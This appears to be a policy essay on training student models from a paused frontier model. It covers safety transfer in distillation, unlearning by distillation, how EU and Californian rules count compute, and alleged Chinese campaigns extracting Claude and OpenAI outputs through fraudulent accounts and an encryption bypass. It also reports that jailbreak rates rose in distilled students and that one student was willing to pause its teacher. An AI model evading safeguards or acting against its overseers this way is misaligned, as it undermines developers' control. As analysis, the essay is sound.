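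Adding safe answers to the training data may not be enough to make a student safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make small models harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering dangerous requests, by fine-tuning them on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher 3.1% of the time. Against one student, a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, the rate rose from 5.0% before fine-tuning to 21.6% afterwards, and repeated runs averaged almost 20%. The other students also became less safe overall.

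*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared students trained on different teachers' safety reasoning and found that a more capable teacher doesn't necessarily make a safer student. Safeguards can pass to the student when developers design the distillation to transfer them. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers steered a teacher so strongly towards safety that it refused nearly every harmless request, yet its students learned the safety behaviour without the excessive refusals.

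A student's refusals are also a poor guide to its other habits. Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between their students on two standard tests of harmful requests, even where the students differed greatly in their willingness to accept harm when acting as managers. A developer that checked only whether a student refused dangerous requests could miss the habit that led it to pause the teacher.

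### Using distillation to remove a skill

Distillation trains a student to copy a teacher's behavior, and may not pass on abilities that the teacher would show only after a little more training. This could help with unlearning, which trains a model to stop showing a skill, because the skill usually returns after a few steps of fine-tuning. To remove skills, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a student with random starting weights to match the output probabilities of a model that had been through unlearning.

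The first test used a model with 100 million weights, pretrained on equal amounts of English and Korean. The researchers suppressed its Korean, distilled the suppressed model into a fresh student, then tried to teach both models Korean again. The suppressed model recovered quickly. The student took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never seen Korean. The same method also removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

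Starting with a fresh student was essential. The researchers also trained the original bilingual model to match a model that had never seen Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than a fresh student trained to match the same model, so its weights had evidently kept much of its knowledge of Korean even though its outputs no longer showed it.

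Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ = (1 − α) θₛ + α β N

Here θₛ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the amount of noise. Raising α from 0 towards 1 damages the copy more, which makes the skill harder to restore, but repairing the copy then takes more compute. At the strongest setting, the skill was as hard to restore as it would be in a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% of the compute that retraining would take. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would need labels for all of it.

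The researchers measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. If the teacher is as large as the student, running it adds about a third to each step by standard estimates, bringing the total to roughly 80–107% of the compute needed for retraining. If the result held for a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, removing a skill this thoroughly would take 4.8 to 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the original training run.

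The method did less well in a more realistic test, in which Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, on text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

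Hacking skills may be harder to remove than Korean. A model can lose Korean and keep its English, but OpenAI's study of cyber skills suggests that attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. Distillation also worked less well in the arithmetic test when unlearning had separated the skills poorly. Even so, the best argument for letting a developer train students on a paused model is that a ban on all such training would also rule out a promising way to make a safer replacement.

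### Which reasons for a pause follow the student

If a model is paused because of a dangerous skill, the pause should cover its students by default, since the training is meant to pass on skills and even harmless examples can help pass on the dangerous one. A developer could qualify for an exception by suppressing the skill before distillation, then showing that determined attempts to retrain the student don't quickly bring it back.

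How the developer makes the data matters much more when the fault is a bad habit. Using only text, sticking to technical questions and choosing a different base model all seem to reduce the risk, but Tang and Yen's Granite students had all three protections and still became less careful. Testing the teacher isn't enough to predict what the student will learn. When Tang and colleagues moved statements of a preference from the end of a teacher's training documents to the beginning, students learned much less of the preference, although the teacher was about as biased as before. The developer therefore has to test the student itself for the fault that led to the pause, using many different prompts.

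Some pauses have little to do with a model's weights. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was partly about a gap in its network controls. A student cannot inherit that gap, but it could find it if it were trained as an agent behind the same controls.

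## What a count of training compute leaves out

Some AI laws apply their strictest duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and some proposals for a pause use the same kind of limit. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, when there is no finished model to test, and for ordinary training it is a fair guide to how capable the model will be. It is a worse guide for a student model, because part of the student's capability comes from the compute used to train its teacher. Regulators therefore have to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count in the student's total.

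### One student, four totals

By the standard estimates, training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP and generating text takes about 2 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights used per token and D is the number of tokens.

Suppose a developer has paused a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses 200 billion weights per token. Ordinary training would use that much compute on about 400 trillion tokens, far more text than developers are known to use for pretraining, so much of it presumably went into reinforcement learning. The developer also has a base model with 30 billion weights, which it pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. It now has the paused model write text and fine-tunes the base model on that text. The table gives the cost of each item in FLOP, with a running total, for a small and a large amount of text:

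| Item | 20 billion tokens | Running total | 1 trillion tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Generating the text | 8 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²² | 4 × 10²³ | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Pretraining the base model | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.04 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.04 × 10²⁶ |

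With 20 billion tokens, the full total is about 140,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning alone. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's is 10²⁶. In both columns, the student crosses these thresholds only if its total includes the teacher's training.

Each token takes 5.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write and learn from, so the developer could use about 11 trillion tokens from the paused model before the total, excluding the teacher's training, reached 10²⁵ FLOP. The examples DeepSeek used for its students probably came to only a few billion tokens.

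An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its peak speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 145 days to train the teacher. In principle, the same cluster could fine-tune the student on 20 billion tokens in 90 seconds, or on a trillion tokens in 75 minutes.

### The European Union's rules

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what "cumulative" means. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

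A developer should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Under an annex, the developer in the example counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible and to pretrain the base model, because the student starts from that model's weights. But it may leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". The student's totals are therefore 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, both less than half the threshold.

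The developer also has to count the compute used to generate text that it throws away. If the model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. This could matter when a developer uses the paused model to search for good solutions. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts for each one the developer keeps. A trillion tokens of training text then takes 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate, and the student's total rises to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. But the guidelines accept estimates with a 30% margin of error, so an honest estimate could fall on either side. With 20 billion tokens and the same number of attempts for each one kept, the total is about 3.7 × 10²⁴.

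The annex exempts the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could apparently leave all 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP out of its count by publishing the paused model's text before training on it. Publishing would also give the text to competitors, so few developers would do it just to reduce a count.

The annex names the compute used to generate data. On-policy distillation fits that description less well, because the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. The general rule would still cover the scoring, because it clearly contributes to the student's capabilities.

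If the student starts from the teacher's own weights, the guidelines require the developer to include the compute used to train those weights. Lee and colleagues, who used distillation to remove skills, saved compute by starting some students from a damaged copy of the original model. If the developer in the example did that, it would have to count the full 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A student trained on the same teacher's text but from a different base model would stay below the threshold, even if its developer had not tried to remove the dangerous skill.

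One passage in the guidelines might cover student models regardless of their total training compute. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats everything a developer does downstream of a large pretraining run as part of the same model. If "downstream" includes training on a model's outputs, a student would have the same legal status as its teacher. But the student in the example had its own large pretraining run, so it looks like a separate model.

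Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model even if it falls below the compute threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That could cover a student that nearly matched the paused model, but only after the Commission had found out about it and decided to act. The threshold may also change. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

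Companies that modify someone else's model can use more compute before a provider's duties apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they take on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the base model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute needed to generate a trillion tokens with the paused model and train on them. If the original model is one with systemic risk and the company cannot know or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

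### California's law and the industry's guidance

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The definition doesn't mention compute used to generate training data or to train a teacher model. New York's AI law has a clause on distillation that California's lacks.

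The student in the example would reach about 4% of California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to fine-tune it on more than 500 trillion tokens. Even if the paused model used 10²⁷ FLOP to search for good solutions, the student's count would include only the compute used to train on the ones the developer kept.

The developer would still be a frontier developer under the law because it had trained the paused model, and it would keep its duties for that model. But it would not have to publish for the student the report that California requires before the release of a new frontier model, so the public would learn less about the student.

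In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, published guidance on measuring training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, say it recommends that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches of development. They argue that this would let developers omit a large part of their work. If their description is right, the guidance would probably exclude the compute used to train the teacher and to generate its text. They are critics of the guidance, however, and other researchers have found much of it sensible.

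### Reusable text and tailored feedback

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the current state of the model in training. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study without endorsing its conclusions.

By this test, the developer counts the teacher's compute when the teacher supplies probabilities during the student's training, but not when it generates a dataset in advance. Erben and colleagues reason that other developers could reuse such a dataset, much like human-written text, and that auditors would struggle to tell which parts of it a model had written. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble instead lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

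As a result, the paused model could process the same 20 billion tokens and add either 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to the student's total or nothing, depending on whether it scored the text or wrote it. The table applies each method to the example. It assumes that the developer keeps the text private and uses all of it:

| Counting method | Teacher's inference | Base model's pretraining | Teacher's training | Total, 20 billion tokens | Total, 1 trillion tokens |
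|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not mentioned | Counted | Not mentioned | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| European Commission | Counted | Counted | Exempt | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Erben and colleagues, teacher writes text | Left out | Counted | Left out | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Erben and colleagues, teacher scores the student's text | Counted | Counted | Left out | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |

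The methods differ in principle, but they give nearly the same total for this student because most of the compute in each total comes from pretraining the base model.

The distinction between reusable and tailored data matters more in training that relies on search. For AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself, Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, some 540 times as much as training on it. They would count the search because its results were tailored to the program's current skill and would lose much of their value for another program. That may be true of Go, but reasoning traces don't lose their value so easily. DeepSeek's student models learned from R1's traces even though they had different base models. If a paused model searched for solutions and wrote them down, the search could be as important to the student as it was to AlphaGo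 Zero, but Erben and colleagues' test wouldn't count it.

Erben and colleagues also suggest that developers shouldn't have to track activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. Generating a trillion tokens of text with the paused model and training the student on them comes to 14% of the student's total, so the developer could leave the entire distillation out of its detailed accounts. They chose 20% because it is about as large as the error in their estimates. That makes sense for getting an accurate total, but not for finding out whether a paused model taught the student. They know that small amounts of compute can matter, and the regulator's right to ask is meant for such cases, but the regulator would have to suspect something before using it.

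### A lower threshold for students

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) foresaw something very like a release hold. In one of their scenarios, a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and uses it to make a student model that falls below the threshold and can be sold. They call the teacher an "incognito" model. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines, when the American threshold of 10²⁶ came from an executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

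One of their proposals is to lower the threshold for students by as much as distillation saves. They put the saving at up to about ten times, which would bring the threshold down to 10²⁵ in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU. Their evidence includes related methods from reinforcement learning in which a new model learns from an older one:

| Example | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Best distilled models in one set of experiments | 60% less compute for the same performance |
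| TinyBERT, a student of the language model BERT | 7.5 times smaller |
| Orca, a student of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| MiniMA, a student of a Llama model | 50 times less compute |
| "Kickstarting" a game-playing agent with teachers | 9.6 times fewer training steps |
| "Reincarnating" an agent from an earlier one | 10–15 times less compute to match it, 2–5 times less to surpass it |

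These figures measure different things. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a model a tenth the size took a tenth of the compute to train, which is right only if both models trained on the same number of tokens. For example, DistilBERT, another student of BERT, was only 40% smaller than its teacher, but training it took about 3% as much compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Some of the students in the table were also less capable than their teachers. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings.

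Newer results make a single factor look even less plausible. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning it replaced. But DeepSeek's largest Qwen student may have saved no compute in total once pretraining is counted. Qwen's developers used some 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain its 32-billion-weight base model on about 18 trillion tokens, compared with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for R1's base model. Training the student took little compute only because its base model already existed, and a count that includes pretraining cannot show that.

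The student in the worked example would exceed the lower EU threshold but not the lower American one. A smaller student, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, would use about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in total and fall below both. A lower threshold would therefore mainly cover large students, which may be the ones best able to learn from a frontier model, but it would miss small students with a narrow and dangerous skill.

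Pistillo and Villalobos expected the change to affect few companies. In December 2024, they found that fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and fewer than 40 had passed 10²⁴. They also noted that distillation takes few enough resources for this number to grow, since six people had made Orca. The 2024 numbers are too old to show how many developers a lower threshold would affect now.

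They have a separate proposal for fine-tuning, which is to count it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive the figure from a scaling law in which a model's error falls with the 0.15th power of compute. A 2% improvement, the smallest they consider reliably detectable, then requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute. This is reasonable for further training on ordinary text, but it would be a poor guide to distillation. The fine-tuning in the example comes to 0.1% of the base model's pretraining for 20 billion tokens and 5% for a trillion. The s1 project nearly doubled a model's score on competition mathematics with roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP of fine-tuning, or three millionths of what it took to pretrain the base model.

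### Adding the teacher's training

Regulators could instead take the teacher into account. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest applying the law to any student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, regardless of how much compute the student itself used. Casper and colleagues would get a similar result by counting all the compute and money that a developer spends on a project, including the training of a teacher for distillation. Either rule would cover the student in the example, whether it trained on 20 billion tokens or a trillion.

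Casper and colleagues' main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 cost less than $6 million to train, but part of V3's ability came from an early version of R1, and the figure left out the cost of that version. They conclude that the true cost was much greater. DeepSeek did say in its report on V3 that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It later put the cost of training R1 from V3's base model at about $294,000. If that early version cost roughly the same, including it would have raised V3's reported cost by only about 5%.

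The released R1 started from V3's base model, so adding the full training compute of both models would count that base twice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base only once when a developer merges several models, and the same approach would work here. A paused frontier model differs from R1 because most of its compute may be separate from the compute used to train the student's base model.

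Once the teacher's training is included, the total provides very little information about the student. In the example, more than 99% of the total comes from the teacher, so a student trained on a trillion tokens and one trained on a thousand examples would both have a total of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The count in effect becomes a lineage rule, which depends only on whether the teacher was a frontier model. A regulator that wants to know this could ask directly, without calculating the total.

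Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would make the count less crude but easier to manipulate. With 50 students, each would be assigned 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer could lower each student's share by training more of them. A more basic problem with any such division, according to Erben and colleagues, is that even with full records, researchers don't know how much the compute spent on one model improves the data it produces for another.

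A rule based only on the immediate teacher can also stop working after one generation. The student in the example took 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so if it taught another student, the second student's teacher would be below the threshold. This matters because developers generate, check and retrain in a loop, with the newest student becoming the teacher in each round. Casper and colleagues' approach handles this better, as long as the developer keeps counting all the compute used earlier in the project.

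They exempt open resources, such as models and datasets that anyone can download for free, because the compute behind these is often impossible to trace and everyone can already use them. If a paused model's weights were public, another developer could use it as a teacher without counting the compute used to train it. They suggest still counting the compute behind anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the new project began. This would stop a developer from publishing a paused model's text just to avoid counting the compute behind it. The EU's guidelines appear to allow developers to do that.

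Outsiders who buy text from a closed model are a harder case. Casper and colleagues would have them count their purchases, in this case by estimating the compute used to generate the text. The buyers would not count the teacher's training, because they didn't pay for it directly. If they also used a free base model, their total for 20 billion tokens would be 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The developer that owned the teacher would report over 40,000 times as much for an equally capable student.

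Partly for this reason, Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for compute and cost. A customer may not know how many weights the teacher uses, but it knows what it paid. If the price were $40 per million output tokens, 20 billion tokens would cost $800,000 and a trillion would cost $40 million. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a $10 million limit for fine-tuning models above its compute threshold. A limit of that size would cover only the trillion-token purchase.

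They would also let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, provided it doesn't improve the model's capabilities. Distilling a paused model to remove a dangerous skill probably wouldn't qualify, since the student would also learn the teacher's other abilities. Erben and colleagues oppose safety exemptions altogether because the same technique often improves both safety and capability.

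### What the same amount of compute can buy

Even a complete count of training compute gives every FLOP equal weight. Epoch AI objects to this in a post written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. In its main example, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while OpenAI's o1, which had additional reasoning training and wrote much longer answers, scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would hardly have changed the score. These are informed guesses, because OpenAI hasn't published the amounts or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. They are consistent with what DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab found about reasoning.

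The problem is just as serious for the teacher's own work. Suppose the paused model in the example read 20 trillion tokens of web text and chose which documents to keep for pretraining a student. That would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times as much as writing 20 billion tokens of solutions to hard problems. Under the EU's general rule, the filtering would push a 30-billion-weight student with 20 trillion tokens of pretraining over the threshold. The solutions would add almost nothing to the count, yet they would probably teach the student more of what the paused model could do. In practice, a developer would use a much smaller model for most of the filtering, which would lower the count even if the selection were just as good.

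Epoch AI divides the compute used in distillation into the student's training, the teacher's training and the teacher's inference, and says that current policies typically count only the first. That was true of the American executive order, but the EU guidelines also count inference used to generate private synthetic data. This inference can be substantial. For Microsoft's phi-4, which trained on an unusually large share of synthetic text, generating that text came to about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget.

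Other uses of a teacher are harder to count. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to create whole training environments, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Writing such an environment takes little compute, but a student can practise in it millions of times. A paused model that built one series of hacking exercises might account for less of the total compute than any other part of the training, yet largely determine what the student learned.

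Epoch AI wants regulators to keep using compute counts. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies. Epoch AI also expects that the most capable models will continue to be those trained with the most compute, which would make a threshold useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. This reasoning applies poorly to a model trained on a paused model's outputs, because it may be highly capable as a result of the large amount of compute used to train the paused model.

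The post recommends combining compute counts with tests of what models can do, and perhaps regulating organisations as well as individual models. Casper and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators might apply a rule to a developer or a family of models. A developer that had crossed the threshold once would then have to account for its later models too, including student models far too small to cross it.

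## Other developers learning from a model that stays on sale

A pause on training seldom takes a model off the market, so rivals can keep training on its outputs. The pause gives them no new access, but everything they learn brings them closer to the leader while its own training is paused. Nearly all the evidence on how much they could learn concerns Chinese developers and American models, and much of it comes from the American companies.

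### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September with seven developers and much larger numbers. The table gives Anthropic's own counts, in which an exchange is one request and the model's response:

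| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | Not given | 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | September |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | September |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | September |
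| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | September |

The exchanges disclosed in February went through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers used resellers that opened accounts under false identities or used stolen credentials. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic gave no new counts for SenseTime, which it says bought saved conversations from data vendors, or for MiniMax, which it says ran its own reseller through a shell company.

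Only some of the exchanges became training examples. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up data it had already collected, and that Xiaomi had Claude judge answers as well as write them. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers its answers, and kept some of the exchanges for training.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a smaller effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, peaking on July 24 and 25. OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users making similar requests, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. OpenAI didn't say how many of the attempts worked. It linked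 a core group of the users to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, so the requests at the peak came too late to help train it.

In July, the US government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to build K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In September, the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*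 (2026).

Anthropic says it identified the developers in its February disclosure with high confidence, using network addresses, request details and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Outsiders would need its logs to check this. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. In a June letter to two senators, it asked Congress to penalise Chinese developers for distillation, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

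### Turning compute into months

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the students improved. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated the benefit in months. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, explains the calculation:

1. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad.
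2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
3. Experiments such as DeepSeek's distillation of R1 suggest that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

The result fits well with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

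If each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, an advantage of r times gives a lead of

13 × log r / log 16

months. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, worth 3.25 months each. Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in compute several times over without closing it.

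The two estimates are not independent, because both rely on DeepSeek's R1 experiments. From those experiments, Epoch AI finds that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on a set of graduate-level science questions, but multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. It also considers Olmo 3, which beat comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens, but treats that saving as an upper bound because distillation was only one part of the training. Epoch AI calls its overall figure a weak guess.

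The compute ratio is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 at more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the United States as a whole about five times China's compute. The table puts these ratios into the formula and subtracts the measured lead of seven months. What remains is the part that distillation and other kinds of borrowing would have to explain:

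| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 0.5 months |

The national ratio is probably the wrong one for comparing individual developers, since each country divides its chips among many companies and uses. But the table shows how much the answer depends on this ratio. The answer also depends on the measured lead, which Epoch AI calculates from public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American developers often keep their best models internal for a while. That would make the true lead about nine months and, in the IFP's calculation, leave only four months to attribute to distillation.

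Other estimates of the current gap range from three to nine months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to an October article in the Hindustan Times. Anthropic has suggested that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if they also close loopholes in chip controls.

### Doubts about distillation's share

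Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects, in response to Anthropic's February disclosure, that he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Even so, he did not think distillation was a crucial factor in Chinese models' abilities after post-training.

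One of Lambert's reasons is that a developer can't just add a teacher's answers to its training data and expect a better model. Some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, and finding out which data help takes research. Another is that the best models now need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts, and an outsider can't buy those from the teacher. Lambert also says that Chinese developers have excellent systems for this kind of training, despite their shortage of chips.

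The September figures weaken his point about DeepSeek. Under his assumptions, its 12.1 million exchanges in July would total 120 to 300 billion tokens, and all the exchanges in that disclosure would total 2 to 5 trillion. His argument about reinforcement learning still holds, though a teacher model can help there too by setting tasks and grading attempts, as Claude allegedly did for Zhipu.

The steady gap doesn't settle the question either. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models would not stay a few months behind so consistently if they came from independent innovation. But Epoch AI offers another explanation, that the gap in compute hasn't changed much. A steady difference in compute would produce a steady lag even if nobody distilled anything.

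Chinese developers have also made advances of their own. DeepSeek introduced a more efficient attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, and a widely used reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. The Hindustan Times reports that more than half the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at a leading conference, are of Chinese origin, although many work outside China. Similarities between Chinese and American models suggest some borrowing but can't show how many months of development it saved.

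ByteDance may eventually provide better evidence. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to the Chinese technology blog LatePost, as cited by the Hindustan Times, he said distillation could keep closing the gap with the leaders but would make it difficult to overtake them. He also acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it did not use distillation. If its models stay further behind than those of Chinese rivals with similar resources, the difference would give some indication of how much distillation helps. So far, the only evidence that ByteDance is avoiding distillation is Zhang's own statement.

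### When the leader slows down

ChinaTalk argues that slowing American AI would shrink its lead less than many people expect. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, and calls this drafting. Drafting includes distillation, copying research ideas, and buying training data or practice environments after the price has fallen. If the leader slows, the followers have less to copy and should slow too.

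The article considers two policies. One restricts what developers can use to make models, such as compute or AI research assistants. The other lets them keep building models but makes them wait longer before release. The article concludes that the restrictions would eliminate a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, while release delays would preserve the lead and might widen it.

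A training pause like OpenAI's fits neither policy exactly, because the leader stops training completely while its existing model stays on sale. ChinaTalk argues in part that developers can give up a lot of compute without losing much of their lead. Halving American compute would eventually shorten the lead by about 3.25 months, according to the IFP's conversion. That reasoning doesn't apply to a full stop, in which every month of the pause is a month without progress.

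The important question for a pause is how long followers need to reach the paused model's level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap. Most published figures measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The two gaps are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did.

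Suppose they are equal, and take the IFP's figures, a gap of 6.5 months with distillation and 13 without. All American developers stop training for two months but keep their models on sale. The followers continue as before and reduce the gap to 4.5 months. After training resumes, there are two possibilities:

- If the followers can't get past the paused models without a stronger teacher, they have to wait for the next American models, which come out two months late. The gap returns to 6.5 months.
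- If the followers can keep advancing at the same speed on their own, the gap stays at 4.5 months.

A six-month pause would reduce the gap to half a month, and the gap would then either recover fully or stay at that level. After a ten-month pause, the followers would have caught up. Even if they then needed a stronger teacher to go further, the lead would recover to only three months, because their own compute would keep them within three months of the leader.

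ChinaTalk's argument is therefore strongest for short pauses and for followers that depend heavily on their teacher models. The followers would probably fall between the two possibilities. A student model can surpass its teacher on tasks where a program can check its work, as in mathematics, coding and much of hacking, but each advance takes compute that Chinese developers are short of. The lack of new teacher models is likely to slow them most on tasks where good work is hard to check.

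The argument is much weaker when only one company pauses, because followers can switch to another company's models. Anthropic says Zhipu did this when it was looking for cyber skills, although because of safeguards rather than a pause. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable and turned to another American developer's leading model, while using the older Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the results. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days were too short to change the gap much, and developers could still train on outputs from Anthropic's and Google's models.

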